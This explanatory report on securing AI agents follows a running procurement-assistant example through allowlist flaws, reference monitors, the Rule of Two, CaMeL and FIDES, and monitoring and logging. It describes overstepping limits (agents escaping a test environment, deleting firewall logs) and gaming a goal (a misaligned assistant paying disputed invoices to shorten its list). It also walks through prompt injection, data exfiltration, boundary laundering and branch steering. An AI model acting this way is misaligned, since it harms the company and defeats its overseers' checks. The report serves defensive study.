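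OSV's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, attributes the leak to an overly broad list of commands treated as safe and rates its severity 7.1 out of 10. A similar flaw appeared in 2026. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code*, the agent could open any page on the website Hugging Face without asking, because the whole site was on its approved list. Anybody can publish there, so some of those pages belonged to attackers.

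Each list approved a command or a website by name without restricting how the agent could use it. The procurement assistant's seemingly harmless permission to send suppliers confirmations likewise doesn't restrict what those confirmations say. A supplier who could manipulate the assistant might have it include a competitor's prices. The company could reduce this risk by having the assistant fill in only the invoice number and date in a fixed message.

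### Three obstacles to writing the rules

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that a reference monitor is only as good as its policy and gives three reasons why good policies for agents are hard to write.

The policy has to come from ordinary language, because Keller doesn't write rules about tools and arguments. She says, "Pay the usual suppliers, but check with me if anything looks odd." A rule can't test whether an invoice looks odd until someone has decided what counts as odd. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that users who have to translate their protection needs into a very different language will make mistakes.

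Ideally, the formal policy would exactly match what the person meant in every situation the agent could reach. No program can fully check this, because the original sentence is ambiguous. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes making this easier by defining terms such as "sensitive" in advance and restricting how requests and rules can be written. In a purchasing department, Keller could choose suppliers and a spending limit from a form. The rules would then follow directly from her choices, but she could give the assistant only tasks that the form covers.

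A second difficulty is that a language model can make mistakes when it writes or enforces a policy. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) had a model translate written requirements into Rego, a common language for access rules. The model got the policy wrong for 62.5% of requirements to deny something, often because it wrote no active rule against the action. It also omitted the necessary condition in 60% of policies that depended on ownership. In one typical error, a rule for "the assigned nurse" gave access to every nurse. The policies were valid Rego, so an ordinary syntax check wouldn't have found the mistakes.

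These error rates and Progent's good results can both be right, because the two studies measured different things. Progent's tests counted successful attacks, and a policy can contain mistakes that no attack in the benchmark exploits. Progent also blocks whatever no rule allows, so a missing prohibition does less harm, but a missing condition is still dangerous. If the policy model left the invoice number out of the rule for invoice 2291, the assistant could pay any invoice up to €6,000.

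Some developers have a second model check each action instead of writing rules. The second model then takes the place of the reference monitor, but attackers can manipulate it too. They can craft one text that gets past both models. Nobody can prove that the second model will decide correctly, because there is no exact specification to check its decisions against.

The third obstacle is what the paper calls a semantic gap. People state rules at a different level from the actions those rules are meant to govern. Keller's rule might be to pay only for goods the company ordered, but the finance system receives an invoice number, an amount and an account, none of which shows whether anybody ordered the goods. In ordinary computing, each layer enforces rules about things it can recognize. The operating system controls files, and the browser controls which data each website receives. An agent goes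 straight from a broad request to a low-level action, with no layer in between that can interpret both. This gap made the `ping` leak possible, because the intended rule was to send no data to strangers, but the monitor checked only the name of a command.

A company can close part of the gap by giving the monitor more records to check. If the finance system requires a matching purchase order and a delivery receipt for every payment, it can enforce something close to Keller's rule. Many companies already require this of their clerks. It works for the procurement assistant too, as long as someone else enters the orders and receipts.

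### Would better models make limits unnecessary?

The newest models resist injection far better than GPT-4o, and developers can also train models to use less authority. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) penalised a small open model whenever it used more authority than its task required. These errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the share of test runs in which the model completed the task safely rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. If such improvements continue, a company might reasonably ask whether it still needs reference monitors and policies.

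*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives two reasons to enforce permissions with a reference monitor instead of leaving them to the model. The first is that ordinary language is ambiguous, so a model that infers from it what its user has authorised will sometimes be wrong. This argument is only partly convincing, since someone has to derive the monitor's policy from the same ambiguous language, but people can read a written policy and correct it before anything goes wrong. The second reason is that a reference monitor applies the same rule every time, while a model's behaviour can vary from run to run and with small changes in its input. A model that has refused an attack many times may still accept the next version.

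Limits also cap how much a successful attack can cost the company, whereas a more resistant model only makes a loss less likely. If the policy allows one payment of at most €6,000, the company can't lose more than that on the task. Tu and Tu likewise recommend their training as an extra layer that does not replace permission checks.

Better models will probably make limits more practical because they should write better policies. When Shi and colleagues tried different models for writing policies, attack success on AgentDojo ranged from 1% with the best model to just under 5% with the worst. A more capable agent may also be better at finding gaps in its limits, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they escaped from a test environment. This risk justifies building the monitor carefully, but not relying on the model alone.

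### What limits cost

Tight limits sometimes block legitimate work, because nobody can know everything a task will require in advance. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The agent learns only from the email that it has to summarise other messages and post the summary on Slack. It couldn't do this if its initial policy were final. But an attacker's request for more permissions would also arrive as text in an email. In the AgentDojo tests, agents completed fewer tasks when their initial policy stayed fixed than when Progent could update it and approved every expansion.

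The procurement assistant would have the same problem. A supplier that really had changed banks would not be paid until someone updated the file. An invoice for €6,150 would be held because of an unexpected freight charge. The company can reduce these delays by setting looser limits for small payments to established suppliers, if it accepts that it will sometimes lose a small payment.

Blocking a call can also lead an agent to try a more powerful tool, as agents tend to do after a failure. Progent's standard error message prompts the agent to try other tools or arguments, which lets it finish its task after a failed attack but may also encourage this. If the company blocks the payment tool but leaves the assistant a general tool for running commands, the assistant may try to pay that way. The limits therefore have to cover every tool that could have the same effect as the blocked one.

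Such limits are hard to apply when an agent operates software through its screen. Progent's rules need calls with a named tool and readable arguments, such as an account number and an amount. An agent that pays invoices by clicking through a finance program produces only clicks at certain positions, and it is hard to identify the invoice from a position. If the company wants to limit individual payments, it should connect the assistant to the finance system through a dedicated payment tool, even if using the existing screens would be quicker to set up.

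## Can an agent handle untrusted text and private data safely?

Permissions determine which data an agent can open and which tools it can use, but not what it does with the data. The procurement assistant has to read Orlo's contract to check Orlo's invoices, and it has to write to other suppliers. Neither permission prevents it from emailing Orlo's prices to a competitor. A clerk could do that too, but the company trusts her to know that she shouldn't.

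The assistant's model may also have learned this, but text from an outsider can mislead it. The company therefore needs software to enforce what it leaves to the clerk's judgement. The software can prevent the assistant from combining certain abilities, or track each piece of data as the assistant uses it.

### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Text planted in the untrusted content can lead the agent to fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. Taking away any one of the three abilities prevents this.

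Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts. The vendors usually responded by closing the channel the data left through. But a company that assembles an agent from separate tools can combine untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out without noticing. Sometimes a single tool provides all three. A connector for GitHub could read public reports that anybody can file, open private code and publish changes.

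Willison's rule covers only theft of data, while the stranger with the false invoice wants money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes making a payment or deleting a file. If a task needs all three properties, a person has to supervise the agent, or the company needs some other reliable check.

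The procurement assistant has all three properties as soon as it opens the mailbox. The rule therefore forbids the job the company bought it for, which was to take an invoice from an email, compare it with the contract and pay it without supervision. The company could remove one property and keep part of the job.

| What the assistant gives up | What it can still do alone | What it can no longer do alone |
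|---|---|---|
| Text from outsiders | Pay for orders that staff have entered, and notify suppliers | Process an invoice that arrives by email |
| Contracts and the finance system | Answer strangers' questions about opening hours or delivery addresses | Check a price or pay anyone |
| Sending and paying | Compare invoices with contracts, and draft payments and replies for a colleague | Approve the payment or send the reply |

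Giving up outside text is harder than it looks, because suppliers wrote parts of the contracts.

Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session if the change breaks the chain of attack. For example, the assistant could research suppliers on the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens the contracts. Text planted on the web might still mislead it, but it could not send the contracts out.

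In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the addition of changing state, but he soon objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changing state as safe, when that combination can do harm even without private data. For example, a stranger might trick an assistant that has no access to contracts into sending suppliers false cancellations in the company's name. Meta also acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. The rule provides little protection against misalignment either, since an assistant that reads no outside text can still pay disputed invoices to shorten its list.

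### Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

The Rule of Two treats the agent as a single unit, but a developer can keep more of the agent's usefulness by dividing it into parts with different abilities. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

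| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless it is in the request itself |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the contents of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
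| Dual model | One model plans without seeing outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools | Falsify the values that the reading model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which ordinary software then runs | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the choice of action, but not the wording of the answer |

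One of their examples resembles the procurement assistant's work. A user asks an agent to find this month's invoices among some files and email them to the accounts department. Instructions hidden in one malicious file could make a simple agent send other files to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model looks at each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. The malicious file can then only get itself counted as an invoice, which the attacker could also achieve by submitting a fake one.

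The design protects the other files, but the fake invoice still reaches the accounts department. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also accept that their designs can't handle arbitrary tasks. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what useful work a more limited agent can do.

### Labels, and a check before each action

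These designs restrict the agent's actions, but a planned and legitimate message can still contain the wrong information. To address this, information-flow control labels data by origin and sensitivity, and restricts where the data may go or what it may influence. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea to Dorothy Denning's 1976 work on secure computer systems. At Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues adapted it to agents in a system called FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

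A label in FIDES has an integrity part, which records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality part, which lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the software labels the result untrusted if either piece was untrusted, and lists as readers only the people who may read both pieces.

Suppose another supplier, Brandt, emails the purchasing department to ask what price it would have to beat. Keller asks the assistant to reply, and the assistant opens Orlo's contract to look up the price. The company's lawyers have checked the contract, so the company treats it as trusted.

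| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Orlo's contract | Trusted | Keller, Orlo |
| Brandt's email | Untrusted | Keller, Brandt |
| Draft reply based on both | Untrusted | Keller |

The list of readers for the draft is the intersection of the other two lists:

{Keller, Orlo} ∩ {Keller, Brandt} = {Keller}

Before the assistant sends anything, the reference monitor compares the recipients with this list. Brandt isn't on it, so the monitor blocks the reply. The assistant may still show the draft to Keller. The monitor doesn't need to understand the message or detect an attack. There is no attack here, since Brandt has only asked a question that the assistant shouldn't answer.

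If the assistant had written the reply from Brandt's email alone, both Keller and Brandt would be allowed to read it, and it would pass the confidentiality rule. But the reply would still be untrusted. Costa and colleagues describe a second rule for this, under which the monitor permits a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the request for it. The company has to decide which actions count as consequential. If it includes all outgoing email, the assistant can't answer any supplier by itself. If it includes only payments, Brandt may be able to manipulate what the assistant writes back, but the confidentiality rule still keeps Orlo's prices out of the reply.

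### Why labels spread

The monitor would also block a reply that declined to name a price, because the contract was in the prompt when the model wrote the reply. A language model uses its whole prompt at once, and the software can't tell which parts influenced a particular sentence, so it has to give everything the model writes the combined label of everything in the prompt. After the assistant reads one email from a stranger, all its later requests in that session are labeled untrusted.

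FIDES limits this by keeping such data out of the prompt. When a tool returns an untrusted email, the software stores the text and shows the model only a placeholder, such as "email 1, body". The model can ask to send the text to Keller without reading it, so its prompt and its decision to send the message both remain trusted.

When the main model needs information about the text, it can send a query to an isolated model that has no tools, and the software stores the answer in another variable. If the main model has to read the answer to choose its next step, FIDES can restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. For example, the isolated model could indicate whether an email contains an invoice. Text planted in the email could make the answer wrong, but a yes or no is too short to carry an instruction, so the company may decide to let the assistant act on it.

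Labels can also get lost, for example when an agent rewords a text or saves it in memory and uses it weeks later. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system for tracing such cases. In 400 scenarios covering 20 agent frameworks, it detected data moving from source to action substantially better than FIDES did. But NeuroTaint is an offline auditing tool, so it could help an investigator find the email behind a bad payment but wouldn't block the payment.

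### CaMeL: turning the request into a program

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, has the model write the whole task as a program before it reads any outside data. It builds on the dual-model design that Willison proposed in 2023 and corrects a flaw in it. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) illustrates the flaw with a request to send Bob a document he asked for at a meeting. Bob's address is in the meeting notes, so the isolated model has to extract it. Text planted in the notes can make that model return the attacker's address instead. The planning model never receives the address itself, so it sends the document to the attacker.

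CaMeL prevents this by recording where each value came from. Suppose Keller asks the assistant to pay Orlo's latest invoice if it matches the contract. The planning model might write this program, in a restricted version of the programming language Python:

```
invoice = read_latest_email(sender="Orlo")
amount  = ask_isolated_model("What is the total?", invoice)
account = ask_isolated_model("Which bank account?", invoice)
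price   = read_contract_price("Orlo")
if amount == price:
    approve_payment(account, amount)
```

Ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program line by line. Nothing in the email can add a line, so planted text can't make the assistant forward the contract or pay a second invoice. The interpreter also tags each value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system that builds on CaMeL, these tags record the value's sources and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy and allows or denies the call.

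The company's policy might allow payments only to bank accounts taken from the supplier file. That rule would block the payment in this program, because the account came from an email. A program that looked up the account in the supplier file would pass that check. A policy can also leave doubtful cases to the user, such as a message to an unknown address.

Willison calls CaMeL the first credible protection he has seen that doesn't just add more AI. CaMeL's guarantee against added steps depends on the interpreter working correctly and the planning model seeing only trusted text, not on detecting the attack.

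### What isolation costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. They compared it with an ordinary agent, with and without a monitor that checked the labels before each action. Their attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark misjudged or that did no real harm.

| Design | Successful attacks | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
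| Ordinary agent with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack, but spreading labels cut the ordinary agent's average completion rate across the four environments from 84% to 42%. Hiding untrusted text in variables raised it to only 50%. Travel was an exception, because many travel tasks used tools that the policy allowed even after the agent had read untrusted text.

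The zeros are a little less impressive than they look. AgentDojo doesn't come with labels, so the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company doesn't know in advance where an attacker will place text, and if it wrongly marks a field as trusted, the checks won't stop an attack through that field.

Better models lose fewer completed tasks when they run in FIDES. With the checks switched off, GPT-4o completed 23.7 percentage points fewer tasks in FIDES than as an ordinary agent. For OpenAI's later reasoning model o1, the gap was 6.3 points. GPT-4o often failed to use the isolated model or mixed up variable names, and o1 did better on both.

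The loss from blocked tasks is harder to remove. The researchers classed 44% of the banking tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks, as data-dependent, meaning that the steps depend on data the agent has to read first. Many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what the policy should prevent. Much of a purchasing department's work is similar, because a supplier's email often determines what the assistant has to do next.

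The drawbacks of isolation are even greater when an agent works through a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planning model wrote programs for tasks in browsers and office software without seeing the screen. Each plan had to cover every pop-up or error that might appear, so plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 in AgentDojo. The isolated agents kept at most 57% of the performance of large commercial models, even when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded.

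The choice of design also affects how many tokens an agent uses. In these tests, CaMeL's approach used 1.88 times as many as an unprotected agent, while the FIDES approach used 29.6 times as many because it called the planning model again at every step.

### When one protected agent instructs another

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) found that protecting each agent in a system is not enough to protect the system. The researchers asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague called Julie on Slack. A second agent fetched the data, and a third sent messages. All three ran CaMeL, but without policies on where data could go.

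The researchers planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both treated the text as untrusted and kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model therefore read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next.

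They also prove that this applies beyond their example. The proof assumes that a user can ask an agent to call any of its tools and pass the result to any other tool, including another agent. Under that assumption, if any tool in a multi-agent system returns untrusted data, some request will let that data shape another agent's plan.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends to another into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model gets only the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text derived from a tool. The variables keep their tags, so the next agent can apply the same policies. If the procurement assistant passed Brandt's email to a separate messaging agent, it would send the email as a variable, still marked as untrusted.

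The researchers tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. The researchers measured the main loss of usefulness on another benchmark, which involves managing industrial equipment. There, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two.

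GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so on this test isolation made it less useful without measurably improving its security. But the attacks were fixed, and attackers who adapt have beaten every leading model in large competitions. A company that wants to protect its data would also lose more usefulness than the test measured, because the researchers switched off CaMeL's data policies, which would block some additional legitimate tasks.

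### Exceptions and false data

Strict data-flow rules soon interfere with ordinary business. For example, the company may want to tell Brandt that another supplier has offered a lower price, without naming the supplier or the sum. The reply would depend on Orlo's contract, so the monitor would block it. Somebody with authority then has to approve an exception. Security researchers call this declassification when it releases private data and endorsement when it treats untrusted data as trusted.

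A company can approve some exceptions in advance, such as a fixed sentence that contains no figures, but it has to write and maintain these policies. Willison, who has worked on software security for two decades, doubts his own ability to think through such rules and worries about systems that require ordinary users to do so. Labels also take work. FIDES inferred the permitted readers of an email from its sender and recipients, but people often share emails more widely.

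Even approved messages can reveal a secret indirectly. Costa and colleagues chose to restrict only direct flows of data, because stopping indirect ones too would block too much. Suppose the assistant's program replies "accepted" or "rejected" depending on whether a bid is below Orlo's price. Neither word contains the price, but if Brandt knows the price is under €10,000 and can bid repeatedly, it can halve the remaining range with each bid. After ten bids, it knows the price to within €10. Limiting the number of bids would protect the price better than labeling the word "rejected".

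False data is a more serious problem for the procurement assistant, because it can mislead even an agent that ignores outside instructions. In the program for Orlo's invoice, the amount comes from an email. If Orlo bills the contract price for parts it never delivered, the program runs as Keller intended and pays. Labels can keep such data away from a decision, but Choi and colleagues found that most defences against injection don't reliably stop false data.

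An attacker can also use false data to control which steps of a legitimate plan an agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call "branch steering". For example, a plan for using a website usually includes a step for closing cookie notices. The researchers made an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. They tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and having a second model confirm what the first had seen, but attacks got past both checks. The attacker still couldn't make the agent take a step that wasn't in the plan, so the damage depends on what the plan contains.

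### A method from program security

None of these protections came from the way companies manage staff. The Rule of Two is named after a similar 2019 rule for Google's Chromium browser, quoted in Willison's *Chromium Docs* (2025). Under that rule, browser code may do no more than two of three things: handle untrustworthy inputs, use an unsafe programming language, or run with high privilege. Researchers used information-flow control on phone apps long before anyone applied it to language models.

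Companies restrict which files staff can see, but once a clerk has read a contract, they rely on her discretion and a signed confidentiality agreement. The procurement assistant needs a control that doesn't depend on its model's discretion. That control can be much stricter than any a person could work under, because a planning model can do something close to answering letters without reading them, by using variables in place of the text.

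The comparison with untrusted programs also has a limit. The confidentiality rule keeps Orlo's prices from Brandt whether the assistant is manipulated, mistaken or misaligned, which is the kind of protection that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends. But the integrity rule only stops outsiders' text from causing an action. It relies on the model to request the right things when working from trusted data, just as CaMeL relies on the planning model to write a program that serves the user. If the assistant's own goal is to shorten the list of overdue invoices, it can write a program that pays the disputed ones and still passes every label check, because the program uses only trusted records and accounts already on file. To prevent those payments, the company needs a specific rule against paying disputed invoices, or someone who notices what the assistant is doing.

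## Can an agent be monitored like an employee?

Limits on access can't rule out every harmful action, so companies also watch how staff use the access they have. Software compares the log of a purchasing clerk's work with expected activity and alerts a security analyst when something doesn't fit. The analyst then investigates, often by asking the clerk and her manager about it.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) distinguishes two ways to decide what deserves an alert. Signature detection searches for patterns already defined as bad, such as a payment to an account that isn't on file. It works for an agent much as it does for a clerk, but it finds only what somebody anticipated. Anomaly detection flags departures from a particular user's normal behaviour. It can catch new kinds of abuse, as long as the user has steady habits.

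### How well monitoring catches people

Tips from other people reveal more staff fraud than any other method of detection. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, found that tips first revealed 43% of cases, automated monitoring of transactions or data 3%, and surveillance 2%. But the frauds revealed by automated monitoring had lasted a median of seven months, compared with twelve for those revealed by tips.

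The 3% is low partly because fewer than half of the organisations monitored their data proactively. Those that did had 53% lower median losses, according to *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, a summary by the accounting firm Porte Brown. They may also have been better run in other ways, so monitoring may not explain the whole difference.

More than half of the tips came from employees. Employees don't sit beside the procurement assistant, and it has no personal spending for them to notice, so the company loses much of its best source of warnings. Suppliers can still complain when a payment goes to the wrong account.

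The best published evidence on anomaly detection comes from *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system that Google has used since 2018 to find staff who misuse their access. One neural network summarises an employee's role, team and meetings, and another summarises who has previously used a document or database. When the employee opens it, the system gives the access a high score if the two summaries don't fit together. For example, an engineer would get a higher score for opening the plans of a team she has never met than for opening a file from a team she works with.

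To test the system, fifteen Google employees searched for sensitive information outside their normal work, such as designs for an unreleased device. The researchers ranked all staff by their recent activity and assumed that analysts would examine ten people a day and recognise any attacker among them. On those assumptions, the system caught three or four of the fifteen. That is a good result for so few checks in a company of more than 100,000 people, but it still missed most of the attackers.

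Many other studies use the CERT data set, an artificial record of office activity, and often report false alarm rates of around 1%. Kantchelian and colleagues consider this rate far too high for a company like Google. They also find the data set's harmless activity too predictable, so false alarms might be even more common in a real company. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticises the data set for its limited range of behaviour.

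### Does an agent have steady habits?

Facade doesn't cover AI agents, because it compares people with their coworkers, and Kantchelian and colleagues say it is an open question what an agent should be compared with. People's habits change slowly, and a version of Facade trained on year-old data performed about as well as a recent one. An agent can change overnight if the company replaces its model or rewrites its instructions, and the old baseline then no longer describes its behavior.

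Even an unchanged agent's behavior varies from run to run. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 tasks and ran each task ten times. To measure the similarity of two runs, Yagubyan counted the changes needed to turn one sequence of tools into the other, divided that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. If an agent reads an email, reads a contract, approves a payment and sends a confirmation in one run, and skips only the contract in another, the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

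The average similarity was 0.87. The arguments the models filled in, such as dates and search terms, were less consistent, with an average overlap of 0.69. On deliberately vague requests, the figures fell to 0.79 and 0.52. The models were older, and newer ones may be more consistent. But a purchasing department doesn't repeat the same task ten times, so an agent's work there will vary more.

A baseline of the order in which an agent normally uses its tools could still help in routine work. The stranger's hidden passage told the procurement assistant to skip the contract check, so the missing step would make that payment stand out. *TraceAegis* (2025) takes a similar approach, dividing an agent's work into stable units and checking whether each meets specified conditions. On its own benchmark, it detected anomalies better than general-purpose models did.

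But if the stranger forges a confirmation from the supplier's contact, the assistant reads the email, checks the contract and approves the payment in the usual order. Only the arguments, such as the account and amount, are different, and those also vary between honest invoices. Yagubyan found no significant link between variation in arguments and whether the agent did its task correctly, so an alert for every unusual argument would mostly flag harmless variation. Yagubyan also suggests comparing just the first two tool calls with a reference run, since 60% of the differences begin there. That wouldn't be enough for the procurement assistant, because it makes payments near the end of its run.

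Unusual timing is also a weaker warning sign with an AI agent. A clerk who approves 300 invoices at three in the morning should worry her employer, but an agent may do this whenever a batch arrives. It may also finish before an analyst has opened the first alert.

A misaligned agent may also behave badly from its first day. If the assistant has always paid disputed invoices to shorten its list, those payments will look normal against a baseline made from its own history. The company needs a signature for them, such as an alert whenever a payment settles a disputed invoice.

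### Harmful actions that look normal

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of agents that employees run on work computers without approval, shows that behaviour alone does not reveal whether a company has authorised a piece of software. The researchers compared an agent with an ordinary program that ran the same script and made the same pattern of connections. A detector that looked only at behaviour had to flag both or neither. Authorisation depended on the software's identity and the company's policy, neither of which was visible in the behaviour.

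The same applies to a manipulated procurement assistant, which uses an account and permissions the company gave it. Kantchelian and colleagues say Facade's main limitation, even when it monitors people, is that it can't detect a malicious action that looks like the employee's everyday work.

Facade improves on a simple activity count by using an employee's context. For an agent, the most useful context is probably its current task. The software could compare each payment with Keller's request, the purchase order and the supplier file. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners similarly recommend checking an agent's active objectives against an approved specification and flagging any mismatch between its stated intentions and its actions.

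### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a large company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. Its detector catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. On an average day it raises:

- 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms;
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

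The probability that an alarm is true is therefore 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000), or about 1%. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the company needs more than ten analysts working full days, and almost all the actions they review will be harmless.

People tend to overlook how rare the harmful cases are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied it to computer security with a similar example of a million log entries and two intrusions a day. Catching more attacks barely helps, since even a perfect catch rate would only raise the number of true alarms in the example above from 9.9 to 10. For half of the alarms to be true, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 0.001%. Even that may not be enough, because studies of operators in power stations and other plants suggest that most people stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time.

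The rate of ten in a million is invented, but unwanted actions do seem to be rare. In the report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that one group of them occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, or fewer than 100 in a million. These actions were attempts to complete the user's task, with no sign of an independent goal.

Checking only the most consequential actions helps more than slightly improving the detector. Suppose 2,000 of the million actions are payments, including eight of the ten harmful actions.

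| | All actions | Payments only |
|---|---|---|
| Actions checked each day | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmful actions among them | 10 | 8 |
| True alarms | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 2 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 1% | 80% |

Harmful actions now make up one in 250 of the actions the detector checks, up from one in 100,000, although the detector is no more accurate than before. But nobody looks for the other two harmful actions, one of which might be an email that gives Orlo's prices to Brandt.

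The 80% is optimistic for most companies. The detector may do worse on payments, because fraudsters try to make false invoices look ordinary. Eight harmful payments a day is also a lot. If there were only one a month, the same detector would raise about 60 false alarms for each true one. An analyst could easily check two alarms a day, but might check them less carefully after a month without a real one.

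OpenAI's experience suggests that an AI model can monitor agents without flooding people with alerts. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that a monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents over about five months. The monitor raised around 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day, and none at the highest level. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests.

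These figures don't show how much the monitor missed. It did better than reports from OpenAI's employees, but a commenter on *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a post about the same system, questions that comparison. Employees can report only what they notice, and they don't read most of what an agent does.

### Recording an agent's work

A company can save an agent's full prompt, each tool call with its arguments, and each result, but it can't record everything that a clerk reads, hears and considers. The agent's inputs and tool calls all pass through its harness, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as a natural place for monitoring and logging.

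A log of an agent's tool calls is useful because a failure may not happen again. In some runs in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent put up to fifty clients' addresses in one visible field of an email, which revealed the clients' identities to one another, but in other runs under identical conditions it didn't. The researchers had logged every tool call, so they could analyse what happened without running the agent again.

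Investigators can review the saved steps or rerun the task to test what caused a payment. Any rerun should use simulated tools so that it doesn't pay the invoice again.

A list of tool calls can still leave out much of what an agent did. If the agent runs a script, the list may contain only one command and an error message. *AgentSpy* (2026) records the requests that the agent and its programs make to the operating system, which show the files they opened, the other programs they started and the computers they contacted. The procurement assistant can't run scripts, so the company mainly needs the records from its email and finance systems.

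The assistant also shouldn't be able to alter those records. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent's broad permissions let it delete the logs. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete records.

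### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If the procurement assistant wrote that a rule in an email exempted an invoice from the contract check, an analyst or a second model could spot the injection before the payment went through. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only actions and outputs.

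However, the company may see only a summary of it, which may leave out the sentence an investigator needs. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic offers customers a mode that returns the full text, while OpenAI provides only summaries for GPT-5.5 and its o-series models.

It is also uncertain how closely written reasoning reflects what drives an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, separate four properties that people often treat as one:

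- visibility, whether anyone can read the reasoning;
- faithfulness, whether it reflects the model's internal computation;
- localisability, whether researchers can isolate a compact mechanism that causes the behaviour;
- monitorability, whether a monitor can detect the behaviour in question.

Experiments on three open models show that evidence for one property doesn't establish another. When models reasoned about security flaws in code, the researchers found internal signals that influenced the answer. Yet a monitor given the correct answer did no better than always guessing the most common outcome. In another experiment, the models received hints that appealed to authority. A monitor could tell which answers had changed, but the researchers couldn't isolate a compact mechanism behind the change using seven kinds of internal analysis.

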